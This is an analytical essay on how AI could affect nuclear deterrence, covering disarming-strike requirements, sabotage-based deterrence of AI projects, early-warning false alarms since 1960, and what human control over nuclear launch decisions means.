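In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that a large lead in AI could be enough to end mutual vulnerability. He contends that deterrence has held because a disarming strike was too expensive, not because any part of it was physically impossible. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace were more sceptical in a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article, and explained their view in an interview with 80,000 Hours, which runs a podcast on global risks. The table combines the requirements for ending mutual vulnerability that the two sides discuss.

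| Requirement | How a lead in AI might help | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Locate nearly all submarines and mobile launchers | Many more radar and laser satellites, and underwater drones that follow submarines | Decoys, depth and the area to search |
| Strike them and the silos together | Accurate missiles on low trajectories that cover 2,000 km in ten minutes | Forces deep inside the country or far out at sea |
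| Disable warning and command | Cyberattacks that delay or confuse a response | Deep bunkers, separate networks and orders already aboard submarines |
| Intercept the survivors | Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit | Decoys, unexpected directions of attack and weapons delivered by sea or smuggled in |
| Be confident and willing enough to try | Better simulations, and low-yield warheads that kill fewer civilians | No full rehearsal, and moral and political revulsion |

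A good missile defence can make up for a first strike that misses a few weapons. But Winter-Levy says that one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. A defence that stopped 99% of them would still let two through on average, and would have only about a 13% chance of stopping all 200, assuming independent interceptions.

Disabling an opponent's command systems would not necessarily prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think AI-assisted cyberattacks are the most plausible threat to command systems, though they might only gain the attacker time. The attacker would probably need to stay inside the opponent's networks for a long time beforehand, and an opponent that discovered the intrusion could mistake it for the start of an attack.

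### Whether AI would make it affordable

Pimpale's main argument concerns the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to neutralise each additional weapon the other side buys. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so a rival can add missiles for less than the defender spends to stop them. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival still paid $1 million per missile, the defender would have the cost advantage.

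That example requires a hundredfold fall in price, but Pimpale forecasts only that AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. A tenfold fall would bring the interceptor to $1 million, the same as the missile. The rival would keep the advantage if it could add decoys that cost less than interceptors.

Even a tenfold fall in costs would be hard to achieve. Pimpale uses the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, to show how much of their spending pays for intellectual work. Research and development accounts for 28% to 48%, and administration and sales for another 21% to 22%. If AI made all of that free, costs would still be 31% to 51% of their present level. To reach a tenth, the companies would also have to cut production costs by roughly 70% to 80%. Pimpale argues that AI could deliver some of that cut, because production includes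 office work too and some components cost far more than their materials. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to determine its orientation, can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost a few thousand. Military products also carry extra costs for documentation and security clearances. AI could therefore greatly reduce the cost of a disarming force and still leave it too expensive.

The rival would also have to stay behind for years while the leader built and launched its satellites and interceptors. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that one state could gain such a decisive lead, because American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart. If the equipment takes a decade to deploy, a lead of months matters little unless AI starts to improve itself so fast that the gap widens.

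### Confidence without a rehearsal

In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not make a disarming strike reliable. He reasons that the operation is too complex, nobody can test it under real conditions, and the defender can respond with decoys, random movements and computers kept off any network. Lalwani asks what a president would do if advisers said that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with 100% certainty. To act on that claim, the president would have to believe that every countermeasure had failed.

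A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic paper, shows how much depends on this confidence. Let π be the probability that a first strike disarms the opponent, D the attacker's loss if it fails, and I the cost of mounting it. If a state that waits loses nothing, striking pays only when the value of victory exceeds

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

If D is 100 and I is 1, victory must be worth more than 102 when π is 0.5, more than about 12 when π is 0.9, and more than about 2 when π is 0.99. Leaders have to rely on an estimate of π, which a persuasive but mistaken AI system could inflate.

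Deterrence also depends on how many weapons survive a strike. Winter-Levy says that most academic strategists think a partly successful strike isn't worth anything, but that the opposite view, known as "damage limitation", has long been American policy. A state that holds this view might value an AI capability that falls well short of disarming its opponent, so the opponent has reason to worry about that capability too.

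The sceptics' case is weakest if AI advances faster than threatened states can adapt. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that this could open "windows of vulnerability". A rival would notice a new network of interceptors, but might not notice that software had suddenly made its opponent much better at analysing the intelligence it already collected. Even then, the leading state would need time to test the software, rewrite its war plans and persuade its leaders to trust them. The United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders did not think the public would accept it.

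### How a rival could respond

A state that fears being overtaken can add silos, submarines and mobile launchers. Pimpale thinks this would work in the short term, because the attacker would need more weapons too, but would become too costly if AI let the attacker produce weapons more cheaply. An arms race could start long before that point.

Changes in procedure are quicker and cheaper. A government can rely more on launch on warning, despite the risk of false alarms. If it fears that an attack will cut off its leaders, it can delegate authority to lower-ranking commanders to order a launch under certain conditions. This makes retaliation more certain but gives more people the means to start a nuclear war by mistake. Fakti's *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025), a news summary of Winter-Levy and Lalwani's analysis, adds that states worried about AI attacks on their command systems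 may want fewer steps before a launch. Accidents also become more likely when crews try to avoid detection by driving their launchers faster or communicating less.

The remaining options are to sabotage the rival's AI development or start a preventive war. A preventive attack aims to stop an opponent from becoming too strong later, unlike a pre-emptive attack, which responds to an attack that seems imminent. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash consider two motives for such a war: to secure the advantages of AGI for oneself, or to deny them to a rival.

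For the weaker state, a preventive nuclear strike would usually be a terrible choice. With the same D and I, if the strike had only a 10% chance of disarming the leader, the weaker state would have to expect a loss of more than 91 from waiting to justify striking on that ground alone. An attack on data centres might be more likely to succeed and provoke less retaliation, so it could look attractive much earlier, but it might also lead to the same nuclear war.

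These dangers can arise even if no state ever becomes able to disarm its rival. Suppose the leading state starts building a network of interceptors that will take ten years to finish. Its rival also needs years to add silos and submarines, so it must decide early how to respond, when it knows least about whether the network will work. Pimpale expects sabotage to be ineffective once the leader has trained sufficiently capable AI, so a rival that prefers sabotage also has reason to act early. The pressure to act may therefore be greatest years before the leader could disarm anyone.

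Rendall and colleagues also think that mistaken beliefs about AI can be dangerous, as does the political scientist Karl Mueller in the RAND collection. The newsletter Import AI draws the same lesson from RAND research on preventive attack, arguing that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Governments that warn about AI may therefore face a dilemma, since warnings that encourage precautions can also frighten a rival.

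Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the collection, thinks the long period of uncertainty before AGI is the main danger, and that faster, more transparent development could shorten it. Miles Brundage, also a contributor, thinks speed itself is dangerous because competitors neglect safety and security. Kreps's proposal depends heavily on transparency, because without it faster progress would give rivals less time to learn what the leader can do and to protect their forces.

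### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes turning the temptation to sabotage into a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction. Any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI should expect rivals to sabotage its project, and that expectation should deter it from trying. Attacks could range from covert interference with training, through open cyberattacks, to missile strikes on data centres.

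Hendrycks and Adam Khoja (2025) later defended MAIM in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing that states will have strong reasons to attack a rival's superintelligence project whether or not anyone adopts it. They want governments to make this danger more predictable by agreeing on steps of escalation, discussing what would trigger them and letting each other verify what AI projects are doing. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison has an important limit, because Iran could not answer an attack with nuclear weapons, while China, Russia and the United States could.

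An AI project's progress is much harder to judge than the size of a missile force. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that chips, computing power and data centres are unreliable measures, because better algorithms can produce sudden gains. He cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025. A state could therefore sabotage a harmless cloud-computing project or miss a dangerous AI project. A state might also attack because it expected a rival to mistake the state's own progress for a breakthrough. The spying needed to avoid these errors would look much like the theft of industrial secrets.

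Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor observability makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that large data centres are hard to hide. The first point is fair, but it does not make the proposed deterrent reliable. And even if a state can find the data centres, it would still be unsure what the computers inside are doing.

States can at least recognise a nuclear attack as a reason to retaliate, even if they leave other triggers vague. The clearest red line in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is "intelligence recursion", which Hendrycks and Khoja define as fully autonomous AI research and development, rather than research in which AI assists people. If AI agents designed and ran every experiment in a laboratory but a person had to approve each one, the research would not count as fully autonomous. If that person approved everything without reading it, there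 would be almost no practical difference from full autonomy, but a foreign intelligence service could hardly detect the change.

Another critic, David Abecassis, warns that recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too soon to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would take months to years in most projections, and that states could verify compliance with earlier limits. They also argue that vague red lines can deter, as American threats to answer severe cyberattacks with nuclear weapons appear to do. But a state can avoid attacking another country's power grid without changing what it normally does. Staying within an uncertain limit on AI research is much harder, because every company is trying to automate more of its work.

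Nuclear deterrence works mainly by punishment, whereas Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) threatens to stop a project before it succeeds, which makes it closer to deterrence by denial. For this reason, Hendrycks and Khoja say it needs neither a second strike nor proof of who carried out the sabotage. Critics at RAND, including Iskander Rehman, object that a state that stopped racing would lose its AI programme anyway, so it would lose little more by racing and getting caught.

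The earlier formula shows how strong this objection is. Suppose a state loses 100 units of value if a nuclear strike fails and 10 if an AI bid fails, and uses 1 unit to mount either. With a 10% chance of success, the prize would have to exceed 910 units to justify the strike but only 100 to justify the bid. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that repeated sabotage can still slow the project, force its owner to spend heavily on protection and show that rivals are prepared to go further. Those effects could give rivals more time. But deterring a state that values superintelligence above almost everything else would require threatening a punishment much worse than sabotage, and carrying out that threat against a nuclear power might be suicidal.

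MAIM also depends on AI projects remaining vulnerable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja accordingly advise states not to protect their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. But companies need strong security to keep criminals from stealing their models, and much of that security would also hinder foreign saboteurs.

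Some critics would rather make states less afraid of losing the race. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an opponent's new AI-enabled weapons. A state that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to attack first. But some of the same preparations, especially missile defences, could convince the rival that it was about to lose its own deterrent.

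## Early warning and false alarms

A state that fears a disarming strike may come to rely on launch on warning, and its safety depends on how often its warning system is wrong. Since at least 1960, warning systems have reported attacks that weren't happening. Supporters of using AI in these systems expect it to separate real attacks from false alarms faster and more accurately. But real attacks are so rare that even a very good system can produce mostly false alarms, and AI could remove some of the checks that have exposed false alarms in the past.

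### Two kinds of sensor

Infrared satellites compare the heat of a burning rocket motor with the heat signatures of earlier launches. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two American senators, explains that other events on the ground and in the atmosphere can look similar. If engineers make the system less sensitive, it may miss a launch, and if they make it more sensitive, it floods the operators with irrelevant detections.

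An early-warning satellite detects the heat of a missile's motor, so it loses the missile when the motor burns out, a few minutes after launch. Ground radars then measure the missile's position and speed, and a computer uses these to project where it will land. The two kinds of sensor tend to make different mistakes. Sunlight on a cloud can look like a rocket motor to a satellite but gives no radar echo, and space debris gives an echo but has no burning motor. For this reason, the American system issues an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems detect a threat, according to *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025).

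Requiring two sensors to agree makes a real attack more likely to go unconfirmed. If each sensor detects 99% of attacks, both detect only about 98%. An opponent could also prevent confirmation by blinding one of them, and in a crisis the loss of a satellite might itself look like the start of an attack.

American officers often dealt with doubtful signals during the Cold War. Hart and Goldwater report that in 1979 the command posts held 1,544 routine conferences about sensor readings and changes to the sensors, and another 78 about detections that might threaten North America. In the first half of 1980 they held 2,159 routine conferences and 69 about possible threats. Only four events in those 18 months led to a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior officers, and none led to a missile attack conference, which would have included the President.

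### What a machine would have done

The best-known false alarms had different causes, and an automated system would have handled some of them much better than others.

In October 1960 a new American radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). An echo from the moon takes about 2.6 seconds to return. If the radar has sent another pulse by then and its computer calculates distance from the time since the latest pulse, the moon will appear much closer than it is. Officers soon recognised the error. In a common version of the story, they also asked where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was and learned that he was in New York. A machine-learning program would probably have made the same error unless its training examples included the moon. It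 also could not have used Khrushchev's whereabouts unless someone had supplied them.

On 9 November 1979, screens showed a mass Soviet missile attack at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles. Simulated data had entered the live system for three minutes, and NORAD needed eight minutes to be confident that no attack was under way, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. Ten fighters took off, and the President's flying command post took off without him. In a declassified memo published by the National Security Archive, an official wrote that the staff could not immediately tell that the warning was false.

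Popular accounts are more certain about the cause of the NORAD false alarm than the investigators were. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes it to a technician who mistakenly inserted a training tape, and UPI (2019) describes a drill that registered as an attack. The National Security Archive calls the "wrong tape" story a distortion, because the data came from software for testing NORAD's new computers and somehow reached the live display. After four months, investigators still could not reproduce the exact failure. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

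Another story from this period is hard to date. Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, wrote that an aide woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the President when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. The Archive's 2012 account places this in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) places it on 3 June 1980. Gates blames exercise tapes, which fits the November alarm, but the time of the call fits the June alarm better, so he may have combined the two.

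The false alarm of November 1979 came from test data that simulated an attack. A machine-learning program might have done worse than the staff. With no real attacks available for training, it would have been trained on simulated ones, so if it used only the processed data, it could have classified the test data as an attack with great confidence. If it also checked the satellites and radars directly, however, it could have found within seconds that they showed nothing.

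The false alarm of 3 June 1980 would have been easier for a machine to assess. At about 2:26 a.m., a display at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more. NORAD told SAC that it had no sign of a launch, but SAC still ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and a Pentagon display later showed submarine-launched missiles.

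Hart and Goldwater trace the fault to a chip in the equipment that prepared NORAD's outgoing messages. NORAD constantly checked its lines by sending messages in the format of a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random, and NORAD had no display of what it was sending. Within minutes all the command posts had rejected the data because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different posts were receiving different numbers. A short program could have made the same comparisons almost instantly. The fault recurred on 6 June, when NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the cause.

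Real objects caused two other alarms in these months. On 3 October 1979 a radar in Oregon reported a falling rocket body as a submarine-launched missile. William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, later told Brzezinski that the call about it had made him wonder how to use the "remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). In March 1980 Soviet forces launched four missiles in a training exercise, and the projected impact area of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to Odom's *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980). Better software might have matched the rocket body to a catalogue of objects in orbit, or narrowed the Soviet missile's possible impact area sooner.

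In the most famous false alarm, on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five missiles coming from the United States. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He later explained that he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles, that he distrusted the new satellite system and that ground radars had not confirmed the attack. The usual explanation is that the satellites had detected sunlight reflected from high clouds. The error came at a dangerous time. According to documents published by the National Security Archive (2018), the KGB's main objective since 1981 had been not to miss Western preparations for a nuclear strike.

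A program that required radar confirmation would have withheld the alarm, as Petrov did, but one that used only the satellite data would probably have passed it on, since the Soviet computers had already accepted those data. Petrov's expectation that a real attack would involve many missiles would also have been a risky rule to automate, because an attack intended to kill a country's leaders might begin with only a few. He had no authority to launch anything, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack, so headlines calling him the man who saved the world go beyond the evidence.

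On 25 January 1995 Russian radar operators detected a rocket off Norway that looked as if it might be a missile from an American submarine. It was a research rocket studying the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. His statement does not establish that he came close to ordering a launch, though popular accounts often suggest he did. The crews lacked Norway's notice rather than better radar data, so AI could have helped only if someone had given it the notice.

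### How likely an attack is after an alarm

Bayes' rule shows how much an alarm should change one's belief that an attack is under way:

chance of attack after an alarm = (prior × detection rate) / (prior × detection rate + (1 − prior) × false-alarm rate)

The prior is the probability of an attack, as estimated before any alarm. The detection rate is the chance of an alarm if there is an attack, and the false-alarm rate is the chance of an alarm if there is none. Suppose that on a given day the prior is 1 in 100,000, the detection rate is 99% and the false-alarm rate is 1 in 1,000. Over ten million days there would be 100 attacks. The system would detect 99 of them and give about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of alarms would be real.

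| Situation (99% detection by each sensor) | Chance of attack after the alarm |
|---|---|
| Prior of 1 in 100,000, one sensor with 1 false alarm in 1,000 | 1% |
| Same prior, one sensor with 1 false alarm in 10,000 | 9% |
| Same prior, two independent sensors with 1 false alarm in 1,000 each, both reporting | 91% |
| Prior of 1 in 100, one sensor with 1 false alarm in 1,000 | 91% |

These numbers are only illustrative, but they help explain a disagreement about the Cold War alarms. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June 1980 incidents had not brought the United States close to nuclear war, because people had correctly judged the data. Defense Secretary Harold Brown assured President Jimmy Carter that "human safeguards" would prevent any irreversible step. The political scientist Scott Sagan replied that the same alarms could have been much more dangerous during a political crisis or a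 Soviet missile test. Both views could be right, because officers have good reason to doubt a single alarm in calm times but good reason to believe the same alarm when the prior probability of an attack is 1 in 100.

Sensors may also become less reliable in a crisis, because conventional missiles may be flying and the opponent may be jamming radars. If the false-alarm rate rises tenfold, to 1 in 100, the 91% probability of attack in the last row falls to 50%. Officers who kept using the peacetime rate would be far too confident that an attack was real. One side's response to a false alarm can also raise the other side's prior. After the 1980 alarms, journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and respond in kind. A defence official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

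### How one model can undo two sensors

The 91% figure for two sensors depends on their false alarms being independent. If each gives a false alarm once in 1,000 days for unrelated reasons, both will do so on the same day only once in a million days. If some false alarms have a common cause, both sensors will give them on the same day much more often.

| Share of each sensor's false alarms with a common cause | Chance of attack when both report one |
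|---|---|
| None | 91% |
| 1% | 47% |
| 10% | 9% |
| All | 1% |

Even if only one false alarm in ten has a cause that affects both sensors, the second sensor loses most of its value. An AI model can introduce such a cause if it combines satellite and radar data into a single assessment, because a software error or a gap in its training could affect how it interprets both. The model may also use one sensor's data to interpret the other's. After a strong infrared signal from the satellite, it might classify a faint radar echo as a missile when it would otherwise have dismissed the echo. The display would then show that the radar agreed with the satellite, but much of that agreement would come from the satellite signal's influence on how the model interpreted the radar data.

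The June 1980 false alarms show why a separate data path matters. SAC and the Pentagon received data on submarine missiles both from NORAD's computers and directly from the sensors. The false missiles appeared only in NORAD's data, so officers could find the error by comparing the two. If the processed data had been their only source, they would have had less reason to doubt it. A 1985 GAO review listed as a problem that NORAD's computers and those of other commands processed data differently. Such differences can cause confusion, but identical software would repeat the same mistake at every command post.

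A safer design would use separate programs, trained on different data, to assess the satellite and radar signals before the results are combined. This would lose some accuracy, because a model given all the data at once can detect faint patterns that neither sensor reveals alone. The programs would also not be fully independent, since two teams may train them on the same simulations. But the loss of accuracy is probably worth it for the final confirmation of an attack, where a shared error matters most.

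### The case for AI in warning

AI is attractive for early warning largely because it can compare more data in a few minutes than people can. Saltini and colleagues expect it to combine data from different sensors to reduce false positives, confirm threats sooner and distinguish warheads from decoys. Agahi (2026) reports in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that in 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks, using an object's speed, shape and altitude. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has also announced plans for technology that would find connections analysts might miss between satellite, radar and intelligence data.

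Agahi suggests that AI could also monitor the warning system itself, looking for unusual sensor readings that indicate a malfunction. Equipment faults are common and engineers can reproduce many of them, so there is much better training data for this task than for detecting a nuclear attack. An error would also do less harm if the program could flag faults but not suppress warnings.

Reducing false alarms would bring substantial benefits. On the illustrative numbers, a tenfold cut raises the chance that a peacetime alarm is real from 1% to 9%, and the other side would see fewer needless alerts. But 9% is far too low to justify a launch, and alarms would still need independent confirmation even with better software.

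### Rare attacks, strange inputs and deception

Nobody has ever recorded a large nuclear missile attack, so developers have to train and test warning software on test launches, space launches and simulations. They could therefore estimate the 99% detection rate in the example, but not measure it. False alarms are easier to count, but very low rates take a long time to verify. To be 95% confident that a daily false-alarm rate is below 1 in 1,000, developers need about 3,000 days without a false alarm, or about eight years. For a rate of 1 in a million, they need more than 8,000 years. They can replay old data to test more cases, but those data contain only the kinds of events that have already happened. Each time they retrain the model, its earlier record also becomes weaker evidence of how it will perform.

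Because real attacks are rare, developers might make half of a program's training data simulated attacks to give it enough examples. With the detection and false-alarm rates above, the program would then estimate a 99.9% chance of attack after an alarm, because attacks were as common as quiet days in its training data. Under the peacetime prior, the correct figure is 1%. Developers can correct for this by choosing a prior, but a crisis requires a different prior from peacetime. An officer who sees only "99.9%" can't tell which prior the program used.

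Some failures will come from inputs that nobody anticipated, such as the moon's echo in 1960. After the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, NORAD built a separate test centre for $16 million and changed its message checks. Congress's audit office, the GAO, still warned in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that no system could "cover all exceptions", and four years later it found that false events had not stopped. Machine learning can handle more variation than fixed rules, but it may give a confident answer about something unlike any of its training examples. A new type of missile or a damaged satellite could produce such data during a crisis.

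An opponent might create unfamiliar data on purpose. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 experts for *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*. They list greater confidence in warning among the opportunities from new technology, but they also warn of data poisoning, in which someone plants misleading examples in the data that a program learns from. A state could mislead warning software, as it could software that searches for its launchers, by conducting missile tests in a distinctive way for years and then using the same pattern in an attack. Someone who broke into the network could instead insert simulated missiles, as NORAD accidentally did in its own system in 1979.

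A third party might fake a nuclear attack to make two rivals fight. A state planning a real attack might also risk retaliation by causing repeated false alarms, to teach its opponent to ignore warnings. Senators Hart and Goldwater raised a similar concern in 1980. The controllers had dealt well with false data, but the senators asked whether they could have responded to a real attack that followed it.

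Operators also need to see why a program reached its result. In June 1980 they could see that the numbers were changing with no pattern and that the sensors showed nothing. A single probability would have hidden both clues. Software can show the sensor readings beside its assessment, although officers under time pressure may still rely on the assessment because of automation bias.

### What happens to the minutes saved

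Strategic Command wants AI to speed up processing, but this would give leaders more time to think only if they did not have to decide that much sooner. In the illustrative launch timeline earlier, assessing an attack and reaching the President takes three minutes. If AI cut this to one, a President facing a submarine-launched missile would have two minutes to decide instead of none. Part of the delay would remain, because AI could not make the missile visible to radar any sooner.

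Commanders could also use the two minutes to consider a longer list of strike options, or to launch earlier. Something similar may have happened when warning improved during the Cold War. The radars of the early 1960s gave about 15 minutes' warning, and the satellites that followed gave 25 to 30. In the late 1970s American planners made launching under attack an established option. Longer warning made such a launch more practical, though there were other reasons for the change. Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command, argued that the new option weakened earlier safeguards, such as waiting for confirmation that an attack was in progress.

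Alert procedures can also continue after people know there is no threat. On 3 June 1980, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, because the crew was following the steps for a threat assessment conference. After the June alarms, SAC changed its procedure to allow more time for checking. Its duty officer had previously alerted the bomber force at any sign of an attack, but under most conditions he now had to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors first.

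## What human control over nuclear decisions means

In 1983 Stanislav Petrov had evidence besides the computer's alarm, and he could give his superiors his own opinion of the alarm. A promise of "human control" over nuclear weapons may guarantee much less. It can mean that a person authorises any launch, can stop the system, understands the basis of its recommendation, or has the time and standing to refuse it. An arrangement can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others.

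### In the loop, on the loop and meaningful control

A system has a human in the loop if it cannot act until a person approves. This is the easiest form of control to verify because one can check whether a launch requires someone's order, but that check does not show how the person reached the decision.

Other people stand between a president's order and a launch. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study of American NC3 for the Federation of American Scientists, describes dual keys and rules that require several people to verify a step, which reduce the risk of mechanical or automated error. The crews who follow these rules check that an order is genuine, not whether the attack that prompted it is real. More checks of this kind would make an unauthorised launch less likely, but they would not help a president who had acted on false information.

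A human is "on the loop" when a system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. This can work well for software that reroutes messages around a damaged cable, because the supervisor can correct a bad route. It is poorly suited to launching ballistic missiles, because nobody can recall them. If software could complete a launch in 20 seconds, the supervisor would have only that long to find out whether the warning that prompted it was true.

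Some officials dislike the word "loop". Michael Horowitz, who helped draft the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, says it falsely implies continuous supervision of a weapon from launch to impact. The directive instead calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Saalman (2026) points out in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* that American officials still speak of "human control" when they discuss nuclear weapons. An aircraft that can carry either conventional or nuclear bombs may therefore come under two standards.

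"Meaningful human control" has no agreed definition. People who use the phrase generally want more than formal approval: the person deciding should understand the recommendation and be able to refuse it. To understand it, a president needs to know what evidence supports the recommendation and what could make it wrong, but not how an infrared sensor works. Hays wants software whose reasoning commanders can follow step by step and outsiders can audit, though he acknowledges that this becomes harder as AI grows more capable.

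A person may also lack only time or only standing. A duty officer may see that a warning is false but have no authority to withhold it, or may expect to be punished for withholding it. A president can refuse any recommendation but may not have time to find a reason to do so.

### A president with six minutes

Suppose sensors report incoming missiles and the President has six minutes to decide. A language model has summarised 400 messages and sensor reports on one page. Three strike options, ranked by another program, appear below the summary. No strike will happen unless the President approves one of them.

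| Condition | Does the President meet it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Authorises the launch | Yes | No weapon can leave without the order |
| Can stop the system | Only at first | Nobody can recall a ballistic missile |
| Understands the basis | Doubtful | Reading 400 messages at ten seconds each would take over an hour |
| Has time and standing to refuse | Standing, but little time | Each question uses part of the six minutes |

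This system has a human in the loop, yet the software has already made several choices for the President. It has left some messages out of the summary and ranked the options by a measure the President may not know. Ranking them by the number of enemy missiles destroyed would probably put the largest strike first, while ranking them by civilian deaths would probably put it last. All three options are strikes, and the program did not list waiting, so its choices still constrain a President who rejects the top option and chooses the third, even though that President may feel independent of the software.

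Long before AI, presidents depended on other people's summaries and on war plans prepared in advance. AI could improve the summaries by finding a contradictory report that tired staff had missed, or finish them sooner and leave more time for questions. However, the President can ask a human briefer what he left out and why, and can ask a second officer whether she agrees. That second opinion is a much weaker check if every officer in the room has read the same AI-written page.

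Better design would give this President more control without adding time. The page could begin by stating whether radar has confirmed the attack, and it could list the options in no particular order, always including waiting. An officer who had looked only at the sensor data could give a separate assessment before anyone saw the software's. Six minutes would still be very little time for such a decision.

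American policy seems to cover the summary as well as the order. Hays quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, who told the Senate in March 2025 that a person would stay in the loop for every step critical to "informing and executing" a President's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Taken literally, "informing" means that a person must approve an AI-written summary before the President relies on it. But if the approving officer could not read the 400 messages either, the officer could approve the summary in good faith and satisfy the policy even though nobody had checked the summary.

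### Plans and systems in use

In October 2024 Cotton said that AI would enhance U.S. Strategic Command's decisions but must never make them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* (2024). As an example, he said the following month that if a president told him what he wanted to do, Cotton would rather come back with options in a couple of minutes than in a couple of hours. His 2025 testimony described opportunities to bring machine learning into "the nuclear systems architecture" and a need for more data scientists. In its published priorities, the command accepts "informed risk" in adopting new technology but says that it will keep a human in the loop for decisions on nuclear use.

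Producing options in two minutes instead of two hours would clearly help if missiles were in the air. In a slower crisis the gain is less certain, because planners also use those two hours to argue with each other and find mistakes.

Officers have also proposed narrower uses. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) reports on a symposium where Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command suggested that AI should choose the fastest and most secure route for an order from the President to a weapons crew. He said a human operator could not tell which of a hundred paths an enemy had compromised. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force suggested using AI to predict maintenance needs and spot trends in cyberattacks.

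An error in routing software could delay or lose an order from the President. It would not launch a missile by itself, since the crew would still need a genuine order. The danger is therefore mainly to the "always" half of the always/never rule, and someone who worried only about accidental launch would overlook it.

The officers at the symposium used "human in the loop" to describe two different jobs. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara meant that the President would always decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. Neuman meant that a person would make sure the data are right, because AI is only as good as its data. An operator who cannot assess a hundred communication paths may still be able to check the content of a message. But if the software also processes more data than the operator can read, Neuman's reason for wanting AI is also a reason to doubt that the operator can check it.

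Most of these are proposals. Hays writes that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3. The Missile Defense Agency has experimented with AI that helps pick out missile trajectories in cluttered data. The Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System uses AI to move information from sensors to weapons faster, but the Air Force has not formally made it part of nuclear operations.

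In the most recent outside assessment, the analysts Scharre and Depp (2026) told War on the Rocks in June that integrating AI into nuclear systems was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Some work continues, for example on the cybersecurity of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), but the department is concentrating on using AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work.

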